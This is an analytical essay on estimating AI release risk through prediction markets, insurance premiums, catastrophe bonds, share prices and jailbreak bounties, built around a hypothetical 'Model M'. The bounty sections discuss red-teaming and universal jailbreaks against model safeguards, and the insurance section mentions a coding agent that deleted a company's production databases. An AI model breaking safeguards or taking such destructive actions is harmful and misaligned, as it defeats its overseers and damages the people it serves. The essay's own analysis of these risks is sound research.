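The price of 1 cent is correct for a developer that keeps to its policy. It becomes misleading if an executive concludes from it that the test is unnecessary, because the risk of releasing the model whatever the test result is about two and a half times as high as the price implies. If the model has already failed the test and the executive uses the price to justify releasing it anyway, the risk is more than eight times as high as the price implies.

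The price can also overstate the risk. If only careless developers would release a model like this one, the price will be too high for a careful developer.

Publishing the test result before trading starts removes most of the problem, because traders then learn little from the decision to release. The price after a failed test would rise to about 8 cents. Any private information that still affects the decision would bring back some of the bias.

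Another solution is to decide a few cases by lottery and have the contract pay only in those cases. Releasing a possibly dangerous model by lottery would be reckless. A lottery could reasonably choose which group of customers gets an already approved model first, but this would measure the risk of early access for those customers, not the risk of releasing a model that failed.

### Traders with inside information

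Anyone who has seen the result of the private test in this example could make money by trading on it. In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for trading on inside information, though no safety test was reported to be involved. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the article at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the employee had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". OpenAI did not reveal the employee's name or the trades.

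Polymarket's trades appear under pseudonyms on a public ledger, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. The financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Its criteria included the age of each account, its trading history and the size of its bets. These bets were on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. Two days after his removal in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet from it again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

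The browser trades look especially suspicious, but they don't prove that anyone at OpenAI placed them. To judge how unusual they were, one would also need to know how many equally new wallets made similar bets and lost.

A serious argument for letting insiders trade is that their trades can reveal what they know. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, who liked that his market creates a "financial incentive to divulge information". If an engineer knows that Model M failed its test, her purchases could push the price from 1 cent towards 8 cents and warn people who will never see the result. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a few employees may hold nearly all the useful evidence.

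But attackers could also learn from the price that Model M has a weakness, perhaps before the developer has fixed it. An engineer who can profit from bad news has a reason to keep it from her colleagues until she has finished buying. The CFTC also worries that outsiders could bribe or pressure people for inside information. And many people think it unfair to take money from traders who had no way of knowing what the insider knew.

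Insiders can also drive other traders away. Suppose an outsider who thinks the risk is 4% sells Yes contracts at 5 cents. If one buyer in ten is an insider who buys only when tests point to a 30% risk, the contracts she sells will pay out 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 cents on average. She loses 1.6 cents on each, so she has to charge more or stop trading. If enough people stop, the insiders have nobody to trade with, and the price never reflects what they know.

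The case for a ban seems stronger, because developers can publish test results and employees can report dangers to a regulator without anyone betting on them.

Rules have moved in that direction:

- **Exchanges.** Kalshi bans insider trading. Fortune (2026) reports that it fined an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years. He had traded about $4,000 on markets about the videos, with nearly perfect success. According to The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026), some exchanges forbid more than the federal authorities may be able to pursue.
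- **Developers.** OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, and says that this includes prediction markets.
- **The US regulator.** The CFTC relies on its Rule 180.1, which prohibits fraud and manipulation, including the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Knowing more than other traders is not in itself an offence under this rule. de Silva (2026), in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, disputes that the rule is adequate for the job.

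Prosecutors are already testing how far the law applies to bets made with inside information. In *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, Hively (2026) reports insider-trading charges against a Google employee who allegedly used company data. This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* describes the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army sergeant. Prosecutors say he bet about $33,000 on Polymarket with advance knowledge of an American operation in Venezuela and made more than $400,000. He pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 7 December 2026.

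A ban on insider trading makes the price less useful if insiders obey it. In its proposal, the CFTC says that a price can't reflect informed opinion if the only people with real insight aren't allowed to trade, and gives the location of a military attack as an example. Model M comes fairly close to this. If its developer's staff and outside testers obey the rules, the remaining traders have to rely on public evidence such as the system card. Their price then partly repeats the developer's own estimate, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

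### Incentives to cause, hide or misreport harm

Some traders can influence the event they bet on, or at least the reports of it. In March 2026 gamblers threatened Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, over his report that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. A Polymarket contract paid out if Iran struck Israel that day, but intercepted missiles didn't count. People who had bet on No wanted him to write that only fragments from an interception had landed, but he didn't change his report.

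People worried about such incentives before today's exchanges existed. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding the Policy Analysis Market to forecast political and military events in the Middle East. The market's website gave the assassination of Yasser Arafat as an example. Two senators denounced the project as a market in terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. The episode shows how strongly people object to such markets, but trading never started, so it provides no evidence that they cause attacks.

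The same objection now influences American law. The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) notes that Polymarket took down a market on a nuclear detonation after criticism on social media. The bill, which the Senate passed on 19 November 2026, would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination and war. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that it would also ban contracts on an individual's death. The House has until 3 January to pass the bill. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved its final rule on 4 December. The rule takes effect after 60 days and limits contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming.

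Contracts on AI misuse could run into the same restrictions. In its June proposal, the CFTC said a contract on a federal crime was highly likely to be against the public interest, unless it concerned general crime rates over time. Under that approach, an exchange probably couldn't list a contract on one large cyberattack carried out with Model M, but would have a better chance of listing one on a year's losses from AI-assisted fraud. The contracts regulators find easiest to accept may therefore be the least useful for deciding whether to release a particular model.

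The incentive to cause harm is close to zero at present, because the AI contracts that Asterisk counted were about which company has the best model. For a generous estimate, suppose the contract on Model M held $82,000 at once, the median amount traded over the whole life of the risk markets in Asterisk's analysis. Suppose also that one person bought every Yes contract at 4 cents. She would have paid $3,280, and an incident would earn her $78,720, which is less than 0.01% of the billion dollars of damage she would have to cause. Anyone able to cause that much damage could probably make far more through extortion.

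Influencing a report is much easier than causing a disaster, and $78,720 is enough money to make threats or bribes a real concern. The Yes holder would earn that sum from a false report of an incident, and No holders would lose the same amount if the resolver recognised a real one. An employee who had bet on No would have a reason to keep quiet about an incident, though her employer's wish to protect its reputation is probably a much stronger reason.

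The CFTC also describes how people planning an attack could buy No to make it look unlikely. On the automated market maker described earlier, with *b* = $100, lowering the price from 4% to 2% costs only $69.31, which the attackers lose if the attack succeeds. A trader who knew that 4% was right could expect to make only 79 cents by moving the price back, which weakens the usual reply that false prices attract traders who profit by correcting them.

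Exchanges can reduce these incentives by checking traders' identities, using several independent resolvers and limiting how much anyone can win. Limiting the amount staked is not enough, since $1,000 spent on contracts at 4 cents each can make a profit of $24,000. Tighter limits also give honest traders less reason to research the question, so for some questions a forecasting platform without trading may be the better choice.

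### Prices that change the decision

A price can also mislead when it influences the decision to release a model. Suppose Model M has a 10% risk of causing an incident if released. An unconditional contract pays $1 if the model causes an incident, and the developer has promised to cancel the release if the contract trades above 5 cents. At 10 cents, the developer would cancel and the contract would pay nothing, so traders would sell. At 3 cents, the developer would release the model and the contract would be worth 10 cents, so traders would buy. The price may settle near 5 cents, with traders unsure what the developer will do. A 50% chance of release and a 10% risk if released give a 5% chance of an incident, so the price would show only half the risk of releasing the model.

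A conditional contract avoids this because trades are refunded if the release is cancelled, so the price can stay at 10 cents. But it brings back the selection problem and makes the decision cheap to influence. With *b* = $100, someone who wants the release to go ahead can push the price from 10% to 5% by buying $69.31 of No contracts. If the developer then releases the model, she makes $5.41 if there is no incident and loses the $69.31 if there is one. At a 10% risk, she loses about $2.07 on average. If the developer cancels anyway, she gets her money back.

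Increasing *b* to $1 million would raise the average cost of this manipulation to about $20,700, which is still very little compared with what a major release can earn. With *b* that high, the sponsor of a market that opens at 10% could also lose up to $2.3 million. A developer using such a market would do better to treat a high price as a reason to investigate further, and never to approve a release because of a low price alone.

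## What insurance, catastrophe bonds and financial markets reveal about AI risk

Insurers and bond investors stake far more on their estimates than most traders in prediction markets, so they have more reason to find out how dangerous a model is. But an insurance premium or bond coupon covers more than the expected loss. Deriving a probability from either requires knowing how much of it covers expenses and how much is compensation for bearing risk.

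### From a premium to a probability

Suppose an insurer charges $3 million for a one-year policy that pays $50 million if Model M contributes to the billion-dollar incident. Staff and brokers cost the insurer $0.8 million, and it wants $1.2 million for putting its capital at risk. That leaves $1 million for expected claims, which is 2% of $50 million, so the insurer must think the probability is 2%. In general:

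probability = premium × share of the premium meant for claims / payout

The share here is one third, but an outsider who guessed one half would get 3% instead. Years of claims show roughly what the share is for car insurance, but AI has no such history.

The formula works only for a policy that pays a fixed sum. A liability policy pays for the actual damage up to a limit, so $1 million of expected claims could mean a 2% chance of a $50 million claim or a 20% chance of a $5 million claim. Like the price of a prediction-market contract, the premium doesn't show how far the damage would exceed the limit.

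Insurers have sometimes estimated rare risks well with very little data. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. This is only one case, and Trout works for a company that insures AI. Developers also replace AI models far more often than utilities replace reactors, which run for decades. Still, the case is a reason to take a premium seriously when the insurer knows it is covering a catastrophe.

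### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Most insurers that cover AI today have not priced the risk. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policies neither mention AI losses nor exclude them. The premiums on those policies therefore can't be used to estimate AI risk.

Insurers sell explicit cover for AI risks, but only for small losses. The reinsurer Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Large developers want billions of dollars of cover, and the head of the AI insurer Testudo told a newspaper that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity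 to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Ordinary lawsuits already strain the available cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Policies that name AI can also leave out the incidents that matter most. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a software company's production databases in nine seconds. Cyber policies are usually written for intrusions, but this agent had valid credentials, so a cyber policy might not have paid. Some policies with a $5 million limit cover only $500,000 of an AI claim, and some exclude any event in which one AI failure affects many customers. A low premium for a policy with such limited coverage is not evidence that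 AI is safe.

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from general liability insurance, which covers businesses against injury and damage claims from outsiders. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that the broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

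Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the right to use it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that the insurer AIG told a state regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. The wording covers chatbot libel as well as disasters. AI-related lawsuits rose nearly tenfold from 2021 to 2025, which could explain the exclusions even if insurers had not considered catastrophes.

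Insurers may also refuse a risk because the losses would all come at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Expected claims are $100 million either way, but the worst case depends on whether the firms fail together:

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $995 million |
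| Worst case to plan for | about $130 million | $10 billion |

An insurer with $1 billion of capital could easily cover the independent failures but would go bankrupt if the shared one occurred. It might therefore exclude the shared failure, even though each firm's probability of failing is 1% in both cases. Aon makes the same argument about AI, saying that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake.

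*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the large models that other AI products depend on. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and named this concentration as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers also can't calculate how correlated AI losses are. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) suggests using cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and failed model updates as stand-ins. AI exclusions are therefore stronger evidence that insurers fear simultaneous losses, or can't price them, than that insurers think a disaster is likely.

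### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

If insurers can't carry the largest losses, investors might. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes:

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company whose job is to hold the investors' money.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the company keeps their money in safe assets.
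3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which is in effect an insurance premium.
4. If a defined disaster occurs, the company uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

The trigger, which is the condition for a payout, determines what probability the coupon contains. Reti and Weil discuss three types:

| Trigger | When the bond pays | What investors have to estimate |
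|---|---|---|
| Court decision | A court awards damages | The chance of harm and of a successful lawsuit |
| Parametric | A measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a threshold | The chance of that event, whether or not it does much damage |
| Index | AI losses across the industry pass a set level | The risk from all developers together |

None of these triggers matches the risk of one model exactly. Court decisions are slow, while a parametric trigger may fire after a harmless event or fail to fire after a disastrous one. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. Developers could also write their own triggers, and investors could demand a higher coupon for a vague one, but then coupons would be hard to compare across developers.

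The coupon would also depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. Safer developers would pay less, giving all developers an incentive to improve. But the coupon would partly reflect the raters' opinion, so the coupon and the rating would not be two separate pieces of evidence.

To estimate the price, Reti and Weil use this formula:

coupon = expected loss + multiple × expected loss

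A catastrophe bond's expected loss is the share of their money that investors lose in an average year, and its multiple determines how much extra they are paid for the risk. Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. For AI, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Because this coupon is calculated from the assumed 2%, and not from a price that any investor has offered, it is not market evidence that the risk is 2%.

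If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover at these coupons. That is at most half the damage from the smallest incident that counts for Model M.

### What a 12% coupon implies

Model M's bond pays 12% a year. Reversing the formula gives:

expected loss = coupon / (1 + multiple)

The multiple usually means the coupon divided by the expected loss. By that definition, a 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 6% if the multiple is 2, and 2.4% if it is 5. If the coupon is instead the expected loss plus the multiple times the expected loss, the results are 12% / 3 = 4% and 12% / 6 = 2%.

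Interest can also change the result, because buyers of catastrophe bonds usually receive the interest on the safe assets as well as a payment for risk. If 4 points of Model M's 12% are interest, only 8 points are payment for risk.

| Multiple | Expected loss, Reti and Weil's formula | Expected loss, usual definition | Usual definition, after subtracting 4 points of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 4% |
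| 5 | 2% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

The same 12% can therefore mean an expected loss of anywhere from 1.6% to 6%, even without any disagreement about AI. The expected loss equals the probability of the event only if investors lose everything when it happens. If they would lose half their money on average, an expected loss of 2.4% means a 4.8% chance of a payout. The period also matters, because a 2.4% chance each year adds up to about 7% over a three-year bond.

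For hurricanes, this calculation is much less arbitrary. *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) notes that a specialised modelling firm typically quantifies the risk before the bond goes on sale. Investors can see the firm's estimate and compare the coupon with those on other bonds. For AI there is no accepted estimate and no market of similar bonds, so the probability someone calculates depends largely on the multiple they choose.

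Investors' attitude to risk also affects the coupon. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value a risky investment as its expected return minus λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the return and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. For a bond that loses everything with probability *p*, ignoring interest, the lowest acceptable coupon is

coupon = *p* + λ√(*p*(1 − *p*))

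The coupon investors ask for on an AI catastrophe bond depends on how likely they think the bond is to be triggered and on λ, which measures how much extra return they demand for bearing risk. An investor who puts the chance at 4% and has a λ of 0.41 would ask for a 12% coupon, and so would one who puts it at 2% and has a λ of 0.71. Tomei and colleagues think λ falls when enthusiasm for AI is high, so coupons could drop during a boom even if the models were getting more dangerous.

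A bond's coupon sets a fairly safe upper limit on the loss that some of its buyers expect. Someone who dislikes risk, and has no other investment that gains from the disaster, won't buy the bond unless the coupon is higher than her expected loss. If Model M's bond sells with a 12% coupon, such buyers must think the expected loss is below 12%. This upper limit isn't very precise, but it doesn't require guessing the multiple.

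### What an unsold bond would mean

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* says AI catastrophe bonds don't exist because there is no accepted parametric trigger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurer, says such bonds could help discover a price but argues that they can't replace underwriting, an insurer's assessment of each customer. This seems right, because somebody has to examine a model's safeguards before investors can judge the bond.

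Reti and Weil claim that the bonds would be informative even if nobody bought them, because failing to sell them at plausible prices would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors could refuse to buy the bonds for several other reasons.

**Ambiguity.** An investor might think the yearly probability is anywhere from 0.5% to 15%, with a best guess of 2%. If she is cautious enough to plan for 15%, she will refuse a 12% coupon, even though her best guess is the same as Reti and Weil's.

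Poor disclosure can make a bond look riskier even when the model and its expected effect stay the same. Suppose investors think a model's effects follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with fairly heavy tails, and that the average effect is four units better than the trigger for a payout. With a scale (a measure of spread) of 1 unit, the chance of a payout is 1.8%. If poor disclosure leaves investors less sure and they use a scale of 1.25 units, the chance more than doubles to 3.9%.

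**Correlation with AI shares.** A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, while a large AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to crash. An investor who owns both AI shares and an AI catastrophe bond would lose money on both at once. If losing a dollar in such a crash matters three times as much to her as losing one at another time, she will price a 2% risk as if it were 6%. Reti and Weil suggest that she could hedge by betting against technology shares, but this loses money while the shares are rising.

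A failed sale would be only weak evidence that the risk is high, because there are so many other reasons the bond might not sell. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. She expects the bond to go unsold 90% of the time if the risk is high and 70% of the time if it is low. A failed sale should raise her estimate from 20% to just 24%.

A developer could get more information by offering the bond at rising coupons. It could also offer a second bond of the same size and legal form on a better-understood risk, such as a long cloud outage. If neither bond sells, investors probably dislike the format. If only the AI bond fails to sell, that is somewhat better evidence that they fear AI, although they could still be worried that the risk is hard to estimate rather than that it is high.

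### Interest rates and existential risk

Financial prices already exist, so using them doesn't require a new kind of bond. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that expectations about very advanced AI should affect real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or if they expect to die soon. Either belief would make them lend less and borrow more, which pushes rates up.

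A simplified version of the relationship is

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero, γ is 1 and *g* is 1%, the rate is 2%. A rise to 3% could mean that people now expect a 1% chance of extinction each year, or that they expect growth to double. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish take the absence of very high long-term rates as evidence that markets expect neither explosive growth nor extinction soon.

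The argument is clever because, as in Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan, a pessimist gets the money before the end of the world. But it works only if enough investors have thought about extinction and are willing to trade on their views. Government borrowing, inflation risk and central banks also affect long-term interest rates.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this could mean that investors expected slower growth or that they thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. Those outcomes include both extinction and near-unlimited abundance, so a lower yield doesn't show that a release made investors feel safer. There were also few major releases in those two years, so it is hard to rule out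 that other news moved yields.

Long-term interest rates are of little use for estimating the risk from Model M, mainly because the losses in question are too small. A billion dollars is about 0.003% of a year's American output, so an incident of that size would have no visible effect on these rates even if it were certain to happen.

### Share prices

A developer's share price seems more closely related to the risk of its models. Anthropic became the first listed frontier AI company on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus includes 93 pages of risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors still bought the shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78.

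This doesn't mean that they thought the risks were small. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes investors as worried about whether future returns will justify the cost of AI infrastructure. Anthropic's expected value also moved mostly with financial news. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers cut their estimates from as much as $2 trillion to about $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances. After the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% in a day, the valuations under discussion fell to $1.2–1.3 trillion. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* estimates that prediction markets on Anthropic's value had also fallen about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue.

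A risk like Model M's would be too small to detect among such share price movements. A 4% chance of a $1 billion loss is an expected loss of at most $40 million for the developer, and only if it had to pay for all of the damage. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close, so the fall erased roughly $190 billion, nearly 5,000 times the expected loss.

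Shareholders would lose more in a larger disaster, but they can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would lose $1 trillion and other people would bear the rest. A 1% chance of this should lower the share price by about 1%, which is $10 billion of the company's value, although the expected damage is $100 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this problem, which lawyers call judgment-proofness, among the reasons companies may take too little care.

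A new model can raise a company's share price even if it makes a disaster more likely, so a rise in the price doesn't show that the model is safe. Suppose the model increases the company's expected profits by 5% but also creates a 2% chance of a disaster that wipes the company out. The shares are then worth 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029 times as much as before, a gain of almost 3%.

Price falls after an incident are easier to interpret, because economists can subtract the part explained by the wider market. If a share falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%, and it normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market, the unexplained fall is 2%. But the unexplained fall measures how much investors changed their minds about future profits, including the effects of lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard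 made a mistake about a telescope in an advertisement. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors seem to have worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

Researchers also have few share-price reactions to study so far. When Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that rogue AI agents had hacked into websites, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. Companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft were, but they earn money from so many other products that an AI incident may barely affect their share prices.

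Options on Anthropic's shares could eventually provide a more direct estimate of the chance of a collapse. Suppose an investor buys the right to sell a share at $20 and sells someone else the right to sell one at $10. The pair pays $10 if the share ends below $10 and nothing if it ends above $20. If the pair costs 20 cents, the price implies roughly a 2% chance of a collapse, including whatever risk premium the seller demands. But a crash in AI shares would also make the options pay out, even if no model had hurt anyone. According to WGCU, the Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, amid fears of an AI bubble.

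## What a bounty measures

Share prices and bond coupons reflect many things besides how dangerous a model is. A bounty is more direct, because outsiders try to break the model's safeguards and either succeed or fail. Their failures are hard to interpret, and software security researchers worked on this problem long before AI developers began paying for jailbreaks.

### The cost to break a system

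*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. A thief who could steal only $100 won't attack a system that costs $1,000 to break, but Schechter notes that the attack can still pay if the thief can repeat it ten or more times. Attackers can reuse a universal jailbreak in the same way.

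Payments for flaws can set limits on the cost to break:

- **A purchase sets an upper limit.** If someone sells a working flaw for $100, the cost to break is at most about $100, because a criminal could have bought the flaw for the same money.
- **An unclaimed reward sets a lower limit.** Suppose a company offers $250 for every new flaw, fixes each one, and eventually stops getting reports. The cost to break should now be at least $250, because anyone who could find a flaw for less would have done so.

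RSA, an encryption company, offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys. Schechter thinks this reassuring lower limit on the cost of breaking a key may have helped RSA's system become an industry standard.

A company that doesn't know what reward to offer can start low and raise it until someone claims it. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) analyses this as an auction with one buyer and many sellers. Suppose Alice can find a flaw for $5,000 and Bob, the next cheapest searcher, needs $12,000. If Alice knows this, she will wait until the reward is just under $12,000, and the company will overestimate the cost to break by a factor of more than two. She will claim the reward sooner if she can't tell who else is searching, which is one reason Ozment would keep the exact number of testers secret.

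### Other markets for flaws

*The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) summarises a comparison of such markets by the researcher Rainer Böhme. It also covered brokers, who buy reports of flaws and pass them on to subscribers. The other four markets reveal different quantities:

| Market | How it pays | What the price shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bug challenge | A fixed reward for reporting a flaw | A rough lower limit on the cost to break, if nobody claims it |
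| Bug auction | A reward that rises until someone claims it | Roughly what a flaw costs to find |
| Exploit derivative | A fixed sum to contract holders if someone demonstrates a flaw by a set date | The probability that a flaw turns up |
| Cyber-insurance | Compensation to a customer after a loss | Expected loss, plus expenses and a risk premium |

Böhme judged exploit derivatives and insurance acceptable. He thought derivatives gave more timely information and insurance would probably have high transaction costs.

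An exploit derivative is a prediction-market contract on a flaw, so it has the same problems with low prices and thin trading. Its one advantage over a bounty is that someone who spends 200 hours on Model M without finding a jailbreak can buy No and profit from what she has learned, which lowers the price. A bounty pays her nothing, and its sponsor may never know that she tried.

### When an unclaimed reward is informative

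Suppose the bounty on Model M offered $25,000. It is tempting to conclude that a universal jailbreak costs more than $25,000 to find. But people decide whether to search by comparing the cost with what they expect to receive, so the most we can conclude is:

cost to break > reward × chance that a finder collects it

Searchers might worry that someone else will report the jailbreak first, or that the sponsor will decide it doesn't qualify. If they think a finder has only a 20% chance of collecting the full reward, the limit falls to $5,000.

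Even this weaker conclusion holds only if enough skilled people have looked. Ozment points out that testers must spend time learning a product before they can search it, whether or not they then find anything. A large crowd can also contain few capable searchers. In a public challenge described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people tried to get forbidden answers from a model. Only 339 passed at least one of the eight questions, and four passed all eight.

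The bounty's scope must also cover the flaw. In a ten-question test, a jailbreak that works on nine questions doesn't qualify as universal, though nine answers might be enough for a criminal. If Model M's developer is worried about a billion-dollar cyberattack, a bounty limited to biology provides very little evidence about that risk.

Searchers must trust the sponsor to pay. Ozment lists several ways for a company to cheat, such as ending the contest early or having an accomplice report a flaw that the company planted. His main remedy is a trusted third party that checks reports and holds the prize money. Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, but decides for itself what deserves payment. In the public challenge, Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, more than the $30,000 it had promised.

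The conclusion also fails if another buyer pays more. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) reports that legitimate programmes pay less than some private brokers and governments, for whom $100,000 can be a small sum. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) concludes that prices on a prominent Russian cybercrime market matched or exceeded those on legitimate markets.

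Ozment recounts Schechter's argument that flaws sold to criminals will usually reach the company anyway, because either the buyer or the seller can collect the reward too. Ozment replies that a tester can report a flaw, take the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals before the company fixes it. And someone who wants a jailbreak to build a weapon has little reason to report it for $25,000. An unclaimed reward is therefore mainly evidence about people who would rather be paid than cause harm.

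An unclaimed reward is stronger evidence than it looks because many people search for reasons other than money. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A single winner's prize would have come to less than $5 per hour of their combined time. If their time was worth $50 an hour, they did over $150,000 of work without finding one. The hours are better evidence than the reward, so a bounty's sponsor should record them.

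### The statistics of a null result

A null result is a bounty or test that ends with no qualifying flaw found. To see how much it proves, suppose searchers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of finding none in *T* hours is

P(none found) = e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>

This probability is 5% when λ is about 3/*T*, and lower at any higher rate, so 3/*T* is the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate. For Model M's 1,000 hours, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one jailbreak per 333 hours. If an hour of searching costs $50, this bound implies a cost to break of at least about $17,000 for searchers like those in the bounty.

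The developer would probably rather know the chance that someone finds a jailbreak after release. This requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the bounty started. A common choice when little is known is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. The chance of at least one find in the next *S* hours is then

P(at least one) = 1 − √(*T* / (*T* + *S*))

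For Model M, the chance over the next 10,000 hours is 1 − √(1,000 / 11,000), or about 70%. It would have been 10% if the bounty had produced a null result over roughly 43,000 hours.

The 70% depends heavily on the prior. If every rate had seemed equally likely at the start, it would be 91%. Both figures also rest on the assumption that a universal jailbreak exists. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic says its safeguards may not prevent every one, but someone who thinks a model might have none should use a lower figure.

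#### Constant rate

The formulas assume that every hour of searching has the same chance of success. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of ordinary software. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment's analysis of bug auctions assumes that people find the easiest flaws first. In his later dissertation, Ozment criticises models of flaw discovery for assuming that finds are independent, which may be false.

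The public challenge gives some reason to doubt that jailbreaks occur at a constant rate. It lasted seven days, and all four people or teams who passed every question did so on the last two. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of this would be (2/7)<sup>4</sup>, or 0.7%. Participants may have needed time to learn the system, or may have tried harder after Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. If success takes practice, 1,000 hours of attempts are weaker evidence when split evenly among 100 people than among ten.

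#### Equal skill

The formulas also assume that future attackers are as skilled as the searchers in the bounty. Suppose only 100 of Model M's 1,000 hours came from people with any real chance of success. The upper bound for people of that ability is then one jailbreak per 33 hours, ten times the rate calculated from all 1,000 hours. On the other hand, most would-be criminals are probably less skilled than the experts developers invite.

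Some attackers will be automated, and hours are a poor measure of their effort. Participants in the public challenge averaged about 80 chat interactions an hour, and software could send far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that measures effort in attempts instead. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

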